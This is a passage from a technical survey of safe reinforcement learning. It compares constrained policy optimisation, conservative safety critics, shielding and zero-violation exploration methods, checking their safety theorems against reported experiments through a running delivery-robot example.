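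Sampling errors matter a lot when accidents are rare. Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update. At 50,000, the delivery robot would make only ten updates during training. Each update would use 100 episodes with about three falls, so chance alone would typically shift the measured fall rate by 0.017, more than half the budget. The theorem does not include a failure probability that could account for such errors. In the more complex tasks, one way of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated how steeply cost changed with the policy, so the algorithm took unsafe steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced conservative safety critics, which apply the same bound to a learned estimate of failure.

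To leave some room for these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a second cost in most tasks: the probability, estimated by a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This resembles the fear model, but the added term goes into the constraint instead of the reward. In simulated tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe strip, CPO kept the combined cost close to its limit. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region sometimes exceeded the limit. In one task it stayed within the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, and then the cost jumped.

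### Safety Gym, 2019

Two years later, harder tests reversed this result. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, using 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. The table gives averages over all tasks, scaled so that 1 matches proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignored the costs. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the unconstrained method on which CPO builds.

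| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it exceeded the limit on virtually every task. With the four-legged robot, its excess was 1.07, slightly higher than PPO's. Ray and colleagues attribute the failures to approximation errors and infer that these tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also ran CPO without the learned failure predictor, and warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show any method at its best. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark, described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) later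 tested CPO and also found that approximation errors caused it to violate its constraints.

This makes the theorem a poor guide to how CPO behaves, though it does not contradict the theorem, because the software does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

In CPO, the budget has no effect on an update until the policy gets close to it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) argue in *Embedding Safety into RL* that this is one reason CPO overshoots the budget. Their method, C-TRPO, builds the budget into the measure of distance by adding a barrier term to the KL divergence. This term grows without limit as the new policy's expected cost approaches the budget. A policy on or over the budget is infinitely far away, so every trust region contains only safe policies.

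One of the two kinds of barrier they suggest is logarithmic. With δ = 0.01 and the barrier at its standard weight of 1, an update can use up at most about 13% of the room left under the budget. A robot with a fall rate of 0.02 and a budget of 0.03 could therefore reach at most about 0.0213 in one update. Even by the mistaken prediction, the corridor update would use up 23% of the room, so this barrier would rule it out.

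If the agent started from a safe policy and computed this update exactly, it would never exceed the budget, but it can't compute the update exactly because the distance depends on the true cost of a policy it has not yet run. C-TRPO instead uses the same kind of prediction as CPO, and takes a recovery step when the policy goes over budget. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a safe policy stays safe throughout training in the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients. For steps of ordinary size, they prove a bound like CPO's, with a smaller effective δ.

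Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. On average, C-TRPO's final policies were within the limit, while CPO's were not. C-TRPO still had some strong violation over training, but clearly less than the other methods that earned high rewards. One penalty method violated the limit less but earned less reward. Milosevic and colleagues credit the improvement to slower and less frequent swings around the limit. They leave the effect of limited data on the theory to future work.

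Hazra and colleagues also try to influence the policy before it reaches the limit. Their method, IP3O, gives a small bonus for staying under the limit. The bonus levels off well inside the limit and turns smoothly into a penalty beyond it. IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two of three groups of simulated tasks. Their theorem has the same √(2δ) term as CPO's, but it bounds the error from optimising a simplified objective, not the violations during training.

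*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a trust-region method that constrains long-run average cost instead of discounted cost, and derives the worst-case constraint violation for that method.

### When the budget is zero

A recovery step that only reduces cost can lead a robot to avoid a good route that it could learn to use safely. Suppose the corridor is the best delivery route and is safe for a robot that never walks into the stairwell. A robot that still sometimes walks into the stairwell can reduce its cost either by walking more carefully or by avoiding the corridor. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example in which CPO, with a budget of zero, can never become more likely to take the rewarding route. The resulting policy is safe but earns too little reward.

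Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to gain reward. In the method's idealised form, expected cost never rises from one update to the next, and in finite problems it converges to the lowest achievable level. This guarantees little about safety during training, because a robot that starts by falling on 60% of its trips may keep falling nearly that often for a long time. Wagner and colleagues put safe exploration outside the scope of their work and assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting.

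### A finite-step result for deterministic systems

The newest result limits the step size directly instead of using a KL trust region. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, study deterministic systems. Their method, CCPO, computes one direction that raises reward and another that lowers a learned measure of risk. When the two conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, then moves along a combination of what is left.

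Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises reward and lowers risk if the gradients are exact and smooth and the step is short enough. Under a further assumption that rules out getting stuck at high risk, the policy comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable risk after a finite number of updates and stays there. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only in the limit of training, but the agent still runs riskier policies until it reaches that level.

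The risk measure also discounts future falls, so late falls add very little to it, as they do under a discounted budget. With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls at step 500 of every trip would still meet a tolerance of 0.01.

In the experiments, CCPO had to estimate its gradients from samples. The table gives the episode violation rates over the last tenth of training in four Safety Gymnasium tasks.

| Task | CPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | CCPO |
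|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 50.2% | 46.5% | 4.9% |
| CarGoal | 46.9% | 48.5% | 0.5% |
| DoggoGoal | 4.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| RacecarGoal | 26.1% | 17.6% | 4.5% |

CCPO also earned more reward than CPO in the first two tasks and less in the other two. On PointGoal and CarGoal, CCPO's violation rate fell quickly early in training and stayed low. On the other two tasks, Hao and colleagues describe it as low only towards the end. In a simpler braking problem, both methods stopped the car safely from all 15 starting positions, but CPO's driving cost averaged 39% above the optimum, compared with 1% for CCPO.

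## Conservative safety critics: what the high-probability bound requires

CPO's theorem assumes that the agent knows how much each action adds to its expected cost. A learning agent has to estimate this, and an estimate that is too low can make a dangerous update look safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues (ICLR 2021) train a critic to overestimate the added cost. They combine it with a trust region and prove a bound on the probability of failure after every update. The agent needs no model of the environment and no safe policy to start from, only a signal when it has failed. But at the settings used in the paper's experiments, no critic can satisfy the condition under which the bound keeps the agent within its budget.

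### A critic that errs towards danger

A safety critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the probability of failure after taking action a in state s. The agent trains it on recorded steps. If a step ends in a fall, the estimate moves towards 1. Otherwise it moves towards the discount factor γ times the estimate for the next state and action. A fall at the edge of the stairwell therefore raises the estimates there first, and later updates raise them in the corridor that leads there.

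The conservative part is an extra term in the training objective. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted it from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of data. The term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose, and lowers them for actions on record. If the ordinary training target for an action is T, the combined objective is smallest at

Q = T + α(p/b − 1).

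Here p is the probability that the current policy chooses the action, b is the action's share of the recorded choices in that state, and α is the weight of the extra term.

Suppose the delivery robot has turned left and right equally often at a junction, and its current policy turns left 60% of the time. With α = 0.5, the critic's estimate of the danger of turning left rises by 0.1, and its estimate for turning right drops by 0.1. Averaged over the current policy's choices, the critic overestimates the danger by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. But it underestimates the danger of turning right, even if the stairwell is on the right.

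The extra term has some effect even before the first fall, when a fear model would have no examples to learn from. All the targets are still zero, but the term raises the risk estimate for an action the policy has only recently begun to favour, because that action is rare in the recorded data. Since the term responds to novelty rather than danger, it makes a new safe corridor look as risky as a new staircase.

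The agent uses the critic in two places. While it gathers data, it draws an action from its policy and executes it only if the critic's estimate is at most

(1 − γ)(d − F),

where d is the budget and F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous epoch (a batch of episodes between updates). If the estimate is higher, the agent draws again. After the epoch, it updates its policy within a trust region, with a Lagrange multiplier on the failure probability that the critic's inflated estimates predict.

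### Theorem 1

Write π′ for the policy after an update. With probability at least 1 − ω,

J(π′) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

The budget d, the discount factor γ, the trust-region size δ and the largest cost advantage ε have the same meanings as in CPO's bound. The other symbols are as follows:

- J(π′) is the new policy's probability of failure in an episode.
- ζ is the error in the measured failure rate of the old policy, which comes from having only a limited number of episodes.
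- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage of an action.
- ω is the probability that the bound fails.

The last term also appears in CPO's bound. Of the two new terms, ζ loosens the bound because the agent has to estimate its failure rate, and −Δ/(1 − γ) tightens it because the critic overestimates that rate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe J as the plain probability of failure, but the proof uses an inequality that holds for discounted totals, so late failures count for little here too.

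The theorem claims the probability 1 − ω for each update separately, not for the whole run.

### The condition at the paper's own settings

The bound keeps the new policy within its budget if the overestimate outweighs the two error terms:

Δ > √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ.

Since nobody can calculate ε before an update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's estimates at 1 and use the bound ε ≤ 2. Their experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The paper does not put these numbers into the condition, but with them, Δ has to exceed √0.02 × 0.99 × 2/0.01, or about 28, even with no sampling error.

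The cap makes this impossible. A cost advantage is the difference between two failure probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and no critic can overestimate it by more than 2. To overestimate it by 2, a critic would have to assign a failure probability of 1 to the new policy's actions and 0 to the old policy's when the opposite is true.

The bound ε ≤ 2 is looser than necessary, since by the same reasoning ε cannot exceed 1. The table shows the overestimate the condition requires for several values of ε, again with no sampling error.

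| Largest cost advantage ε | Overestimate Δ required |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 |

If ε is 2, an overestimate of 2 is enough only if the trust region size δ is below about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the 0.01 used in the experiments. If ε is 1, δ must be below about 0.0002. The alternative is to keep δ at 0.01 and prove that ε is below about 0.14.

Real overestimates are also far below 2. For two similar policies, the extra term raises the estimated cost advantage by about 2α times the KL divergence between them. At the junction, the divergence and the overestimate are both 0.02. If the buffer holds data from the previous policy and the update uses the whole trust region, the overestimate is about 0.01. Older data would increase it, but to nowhere near 14.

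This comparison is a little harsh, because ε also shrinks when two policies are alike. If their KL divergence is the same small number in every state, ε is at most the square root of half that number, and the required Δ drops to about 99 times the divergence. The extra term supplies 2α times the divergence, so α would have to be about 50. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 0.5, and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5, which suggests that the amount of exaggeration mattered little to performance.

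As learning converges and successive policies become nearly identical, the overestimate shrinks towards zero. The paper's condition on α contains the inverse of the difference between successive policies and keeps δ fixed, so the required α grows without limit.

Raising α that far would also stop the robot. If the old policy is fairly safe and the critic overestimates cost advantages by 0.14, its estimates average around 0.14 or more. With a budget of 0.03, the filter never accepts an estimate above 0.0003, so it would reject almost every action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that if the overestimate is very large, the agent might never find an action it is allowed to execute.

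### How the algorithm departs from the proof

The threshold is strict from the first epoch, when the algorithm sets F equal to the budget and the threshold is therefore zero. It takes its largest value, 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, after an epoch without a fall. After an epoch over budget it is negative, which excludes every action because a probability of failure cannot be below zero. If the robot's epochs last 20 episodes, a single fall gives F = 0.05, which is over budget, so after the first epoch the threshold is either 0.0003 or negative.

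Even the highest threshold, 0.0003, is too low for a robot that meets its budget. If a total fall probability of 0.03 is spread evenly over the 500 steps of an episode, the discounted failure probability at the start is about 0.006. A perfectly accurate critic would therefore give the robot's typical action an estimate about 20 times the highest threshold.

If 100 sampled actions all fail the filter, the algorithm executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. This is sensible for a robot that has to act, but the proof assumes that every executed action passed the filter. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede in the appendix that, because of the 100-draw limit, the safety guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They add that the constraint held for most of training in their experiments.

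The proof itself also has a gap. It starts from the filter's condition on an executed action, Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)(d − F). The action's estimated cost advantage cannot exceed Q(s, a), so F plus that advantage divided by (1 − γ) is at most d. The proof then averages this inequality over the new policy's actions, but the filter checked only actions that the old policy proposed and the agent executed. If the new policy would step into the stairwell 5% of the time, the average must include those steps, because no filter has removed them.

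The update places its own limit on the predicted failures of the new policy's unfiltered actions. This could close this gap, but only if the update satisfied the limit exactly. The algorithm takes small steps on a Lagrange multiplier, which satisfy the limit only approximately.

The measured failure rate, F, has a similar mismatch. It comes from episodes in which the filter was active, but the theorem uses it as an estimate of how often the unfiltered policy fails. More episodes would reduce the sampling error ζ but not this difference. If the filter prevents nine in ten falls, F is only a tenth of the old policy's real fall rate, so the bound on the new policy is calculated from a number that is far too low.

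The theorem's bound on the sampling error looks too optimistic. The printed bound is C′√log(1/ω)/N, where N is the number of samples and C′ is an unspecified constant. Standard concentration inequalities give an error that shrinks as 1/√N, and the proof of the paper's third theorem uses that form. With C′ = 1 and ω = 0.01, the printed bound falls to 0.03 after 72 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for averages of this kind, requires about 2,560 episodes to reach the same error, which is more than the robot has in its whole training run.

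### Total failures over a run

Theorem 3 bounds the total number of failures during training. If the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, the number of failures over T steps grows at most in proportion to √(SAT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The average number of failures per step therefore shrinks towards zero. Theorem 1 alone does not imply this, because with a fixed budget its bound allows failures at a constant rate throughout training.

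The result also assumes finitely many states and actions, because the proof counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and it assumes one episode per update. The proof drops the difference between the credit for overestimating and the trust-region term, which is valid only if the credit is at least as large as that term in total. In practice, this requires the condition of Theorem 1, which cannot be met with the experiments' settings. The experiments also used a fixed budget and continuous states, so Theorem 3 does not apply to them.

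Suppose the office is a grid of 100 squares where the robot can move in four directions. With constants set to 1, the bound after 1,000 full episodes is about 14,000 falls, though only 1,000 are possible. The bound drops below one fall per episode after 200,000 episodes, and below 0.03 after about 220 million. The shrinking budget is also loose at first. If it starts at 1, it reaches 0.03 after about 1,100 updates, and it permits 62 falls over the first 1,000 episodes even if nothing else goes wrong.

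The paper's remaining theorem, about reward, states that the safety constraint slows learning only mildly, by adding a term whose size depends on the Lagrange multipliers used so far. With the settings used in the experiments, the constant multiplying that term can be as large as 5,600.

### The experiments of 2020

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, and failed after spending 25 steps in them. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it in one task, and push a block without leaving a marked rectangle in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Episodes lasted 500 steps, and the main comparison used a budget of 0.03, the same as for the delivery robot.

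*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* compares its method with CPO, TRPO with no safety term, TRPO with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and an adaptation of *Leave No Trace*, an earlier method that estimates risk using 20 critics trained in parallel. The new method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO and the 20-critic method also eventually reached failure rates near zero, but much later than the conservative critic. Each result averages only four runs, and in the walking task every method started from a controller that could already stand.

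The researchers report "quite a few" failures even with the budget set to zero. They attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory cannot account for precisely. They report that failure rates dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes, which would be half of the delivery robot's training run. They also warn that, without additional help, the method will fail on hard tasks, such as those where the agent struggles to stay stable.

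In an experiment described in the appendix, the researchers gave each method 1,000 steps from the car maze, labelled by whether the car was in a trap. This lowered every method's failure rate and particularly helped the conservative critic.

### Critics that learn about danger beforehand

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) makes such prior experience the core of its method. It first trains a critic where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or a slower version of the task. The agent then learns the real task while the critic filters its actions. According to *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), this critic, known as SQRL, has the same definition as the conservative one but no extra term to inflate its estimates.

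Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries on the real task keeps its discounted failure probability below the chosen threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right about every state and action it has experienced, and that the first phase covered everything the agent meets in the second. It also assumes that every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state, and that any action that can lead to failure does so with more than a minimum probability. They say they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments.

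A safety critic needs examples of failure, but if it learns from a reckless policy, it will rate even careful actions as dangerous because reckless ones follow them. In SQRL, Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from policies whose actions the critic itself filters. When no action passes the filter, SQRL also executes the one with the lowest estimated risk of failure.

In simulation, an agent learning to cross a narrow bridge between lava pits, or go around them, fell into a pit in only 1% of cases. A four-legged robot that could already run at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. At a rate of 5%, the delivery robot would fall 50 times in 1,000 episodes. These figures also exclude falls during the first phase.

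*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent two policies. The task policy pursues reward, and a recovery policy that only reduces risk takes over when the critic's risk estimate for the proposed action is too high. The researchers train both the critic and the recovery policy in advance on recorded accidents, which they produced for the navigation tasks by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

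Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as many on a real surgical robot. It did much worse without advance training, but as few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for that training in a task where the robot had to lift one block without toppling others. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent did not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work.

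One experiment shows how much depends on the first phase. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy and its critics in simulation, where they could start the agent in any situation. They then froze both and trained a second policy to reach goals, switching control to the safety policy whenever the critics signalled danger. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a drone, and in both the agent fails if it does nothing.

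For the pole task, the researchers trained four safety policies and ran three explorations with each. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its explorations, while the worst led to more than 25. The drone made at most seven mistakes in any run, and none in some. A stricter threshold in the pole task eliminated mistakes in every run, but the agent reached very few of its goals. Even at the setting the researchers preferred, it reached about 70%, compared with 98% for an agent that ignored safety.

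All the mistakes in the pole task happened while the safety policy was in control, because the switch to it had come too late. Shortly before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, which suggests that they had seen little data from such situations. An agent could use this disagreement as a warning. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do not offer a theorem, explaining that one would require strong assumptions about the environment and a safety policy with near-perfect knowledge.

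*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also observes that a critic can forget earlier failures once safe steps dominate its training data. The danger buffer in intrinsic fear was meant to solve the same problem, and this method uses a similar remedy. It keeps two separate buffers and includes a fixed share of unsafe examples in every training batch. It also trains several critics and gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. This makes the estimate more pessimistic where the critics disagree, whereas the conservative term does so where the policy has changed.

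Pretrained critics also do better in the newest results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe. In a simulated city, an agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations on a large map. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent had 83% fewer violations than one with a Lagrange multiplier and 87% fewer than one without protection.

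Ascari and colleagues' critic has an easier learning task than the conservative critic, which learns only from failures. At every step, their critic receives the probability that the action just taken was safe, calculated from noiseless sensors and rules they assume to be correct. Their theorem shows that the quantity the critic estimates is well defined and that repeated exact updates converge to it. The theorem does not bound violations while the critic is still learning.

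Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, expect SQRL, the conservative critic and similar methods to violate safety constraints during exploration. Pretraining moves many of these violations to an earlier phase, but they should still count toward the total unless that phase is a simulation.

### A bound in terms of the critic's error

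These results don't let a user work out how accurate a critic must be for a given level of safety. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) prove a bound that does in *PROSH*. Their method, ProSh, gives the agent a risk allowance that it carries from step to step. The agent proposes a set of actions with probabilities and assigns part of the allowance to each. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action, and the action must receive at least that much. If the proposal exceeds the allowance, ProSh mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average amount assigned is within the allowance.

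Suppose the delivery robot proposes to take the short route every time. The fall rate on that route is 0.1, and the robot's allowance is 0.03. If the detour is safe, ProSh replaces the short route with the detour 70% of the time, which lowers the expected fall rate to 0.03. A shield that blocks every risky action would never let the robot use the short route.

Let x₀ be the starting allowance and e the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions. At every point in training, the expected discounted cost is at most

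x₀ + 2γe/(1 − γ).

The starting allowance must be at least the lowest achievable cost by the critic's estimate. The paper gives several versions of the error term, which differ by at most a factor of about two. Unlike Theorem 1, this bound has no trust region or failure probability, and it covers the mixed policy that the agent actually runs.

With γ = 0.99, the error term is 198 times e. An error of 0.01 in a single state makes it about 2, which is useless as a bound on the probability of a fall because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee the robot's budget of 0.03, the largest error would have to be below about 0.00015, even if the robot started with no risk allowance. An untrained critic may be wrong by nearly 1 somewhere, so the bound guarantees nothing at the start of training, when the robot most needs it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that adapting the safety margin to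 the critic's accuracy could help early in training, but leave this to future work.

The experiments went much better than the bound suggests. ProSh ran on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each and cost limits of 5 or 10 per episode. In two tasks where the robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, its cost stayed under the limit throughout training. In two tasks where it had to drive in a circle, its cost stayed under the limit after a short initial period. In the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit, although the variation between runs extended above it. *Saute RL*'s method was the only other one to be consistently safe, but it earned very little reward in the goal tasks.

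The bound becomes useful only as e approaches zero, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list cases where e does. In one, the critic learns from a fixed dataset, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. With constants set to 1, an error of 0.00015 would take about 44 million samples, while the robot's whole training run has at most 500,000 steps. In another, the critic stores a separate value for each state and action. Its error goes to zero if the agent explores enough, but that means repeatedly trying every action in every state, including the step into the stairwell.

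## Starting from a policy already known to be safe

A safety critic is least accurate at the start of training, when the agent has almost no data. An agent that begins with a policy already known to be safe can run that policy until it has learned enough to try something else. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into a guarantee for the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies that the agent runs are within the budget:

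J(πₖ) ≤ d for every episode k = 1, …, K.

The agent does not know the rewards, the costs or where its actions lead. An earlier method by Zheng and Ratliff also achieved zero violation, but only for an agent that already knew where its actions led.

With zero violation, the delivery robot can still fall an average of 30 times in 1,000 episodes, because its budget permits that many falls. The average can be higher because the guarantee fails with probability δ, and nothing limits the falls in the runs where it fails. With δ = 0.01, those runs can add up to ten falls to the average. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowers that maximum to one fall and takes little extra data.

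### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs a strictly safe policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰, which lies below the budget d. It works with finitely many states and actions. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It averages the rewards and costs seen so far for each action in each state at each step, and records how often the action led to each next state.
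2. It gives each estimate an error margin β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action there and Z grows with the logarithm of K/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within its margin throughout training.
3. It raises every cost estimate by (1 + HS)β, where H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. The 1 covers errors in the cost itself, and HS covers errors in predicting the next state.
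4. It calculates the expected cost of π⁰ from these raised estimates. If the result is at least halfway from c⁰ to the budget, the agent runs π⁰ again.
5. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose cost, calculated in the same way, is within the budget. It raises the reward estimates by a multiple of β and runs the policy with the highest resulting reward.

The third step provides the safety because it ensures that a policy's calculated cost is never below its true cost. The optimism in the last step keeps the agent learning. Without it, a robot might never try the short route again after one slow trip.

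The bonus has to be larger than in ordinary optimistic learning because the best policy may not yet be permitted. The proof uses a mixture of the best policy and π⁰, with just enough weight on π⁰ for the mixture to be permitted. The bonus raises this mixture's estimated reward to at least the best policy's true reward.

### How the set of permitted policies grows

Suppose the robot knows that the detour never causes a fall, and has to learn only the short route's fall rate, whose true value is 0.1. If the highest plausible value is u, the robot may choose the short route with probability 0.03/u at the start of each trip. Before it has any data, u is 1, so the probability is 3%.

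If the measured rate equals the true rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives u = 0.1 + 2.4/√n after n short trips. The constant 2.4 keeps the chance that u ever underestimates the true rate in 1,000 episodes below 1%. The later rows of the table omit the slightly wider margin that a longer run needs.

| Short trips so far | Highest plausible fall rate | Permitted share of short trips | Episodes so far |
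|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 3.5% | 330 |
| 44 | 0.46 | 6.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 17% | 8,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 24% | 49,000 |

With perfect knowledge, the robot could take the short route on 30% of trips. After 1,000 episodes, it has taken that route only 44 times and fallen about four times, although the budget allows 30 falls. Because it lacked that knowledge, it has been much safer than required, but its deliveries have been slower.

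The robot can explore only because its budget is above zero. A budget of 0.03 lets it take the short route on 3% of its trips, even though a fall there is certain for all it knows. With a budget of zero, it could never try the short route, so it would never learn that a fall there is less than certain.

### Why the margin sets the price

In this example, the robot needed no data about the detour. Liu and colleagues' agent also knows the cost of its safe policy, but it must calculate every other policy's cost from its own estimates. A policy that departs from π⁰ on only a few trips will look dangerous as long as π⁰ itself does. The fourth step therefore makes the agent repeat π⁰ until the calculated cost of π⁰ is less than halfway to the budget.

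For the robot, half the distance between the detour's fall rate and the budget is 0.015. Even if the robot had to estimate only that fall rate, it would need 25,600 episodes to shrink an error margin of 2.4/√n to 0.015. If the detour's fall rate were 0.02, the distance to the budget would be 0.01 instead of 0.03, and the robot would need 230,400 episodes, nine times as many for a third of the distance.

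The full theorem has the same dependence. For margins below 1, the agent runs π⁰ for at most about H⁴S³A/(d − c⁰)² episodes, where A is the number of actions. With hidden constants set to 1, this bound is about 39 million episodes for a problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 0.1. For an office of 100 squares with four directions and 500 steps, it is about 3 × 10²⁰.

The robot would therefore spend all of its 1,000 episodes on the detour. The safety guarantee would hold, but it would also hold for an agent that never learned anything. The second half of the theorem adds a bound on the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy. This bound grows in proportion to √K/(d − c⁰), so the average loss per episode approaches zero as K grows.

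### When a safe policy exists but nobody knows it

An agent that starts without a known safe policy may choose an unsafe one in its first episode, so it cannot guarantee zero violation. Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result for an agent that knows only that some policy has an expected cost of c⁰. Their second algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier and adds to the cost a safety margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

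This total is the weak violation, so cautious episodes later in training can offset unsafe ones at the start. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes. The constant is very large because the proof assumes every episode is the worst possible until the added margin has shrunk to half of d − c⁰. In the five-state problem, with d − c⁰ = 1 and δ = 0.01, their formula implies that the margin takes about 1.4 billion episodes to shrink that far.

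A paper from October 2026 covers both situations for agents with several goals, such as fast delivery and low battery use. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent work out a promising candidate policy and then draw at random between it and the known safe policy. If the candidate's highest plausible cost u exceeds the budget, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

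(u − d)/(u − c⁰).

After 1,000 episodes, the robot in the table has u = 0.46 for the short route. It would take the detour with probability 0.43/0.46, or 93.5%, and the short route on the other 6.5% of trips. Choosing the route at random lets the robot start exploring in the first episode, without a long period of running only the safe policy.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy executed during training has zero constraint violation. A policy can meet this standard by satisfying the constraint only on average over the random choice of route. On about one trip in fifteen, the robot follows a route whose fall rate is more than three times the budget. Someone standing beside the stairwell may therefore face a risk above the budget once the route is chosen, even though the risk was within the budget beforehand.

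The draw also means that a small margin requires more episodes. Their bound on the lost reward grows with 1/(d − c⁰)², so if the margin is halved, it takes 16 times as many episodes to keep the bound at the same level. With the corresponding bound of Liu and colleagues, it takes four times as many.

If the agent knows neither a safe policy nor its cost, it first learns both in an estimation phase. Li and colleagues bound the total violation by a constant in this case. Once the agent has found a safe policy, it meets the conditions of the zero-violation theorem, so violations should occur only during the estimation phase.

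### From counting to smooth models

Counting visits does not work for a robot that steers continuously, so three related methods from ETH Zurich use a Gaussian process instead. This statistical model predicts where each action leads, with an error bar that is narrow near past data and wide elsewhere.

The safety theorems require calibrated uncertainty, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of the error bars everywhere. To ensure this, they assume that the dynamics are smooth, with a known bound B on their complexity, and that random disturbances are normally distributed. They also assume that a safe policy is available at the start.

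*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of the three. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs whichever permitted policy passes through the most uncertain situations, then it switches to maximising reward. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the final policy is nearly the best one reachable from the starting set.

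In the theory, ActSafe permits a new policy only if it is close enough to one that is already permitted. With 500 steps and costs of at most 1 per step, a new policy that moves the robot differently from the permitted one by x at every step can add as much as 500 × 500 × x/σ to the assumed cost, where σ is the size of the random disturbances. If σ is one centimetre and the budget leaves room for 0.03 more cost, x can be at most about 1.2 nanometres. ActSafe acknowledges that the set of permitted policies is hard to compute. In practice, it permits any policy whose cost is within the budget under the worst plausible model.

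SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, takes a different approach, and its guarantee also covers every episode. The agent may run an untested policy, but before each action it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over. Because the agent checks before acting, it switches while the safe policy can still keep it within the budget.

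The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the safe policy would still have earned. This encourages it to find ways to earn more reward than the safe policy without causing it to take over.

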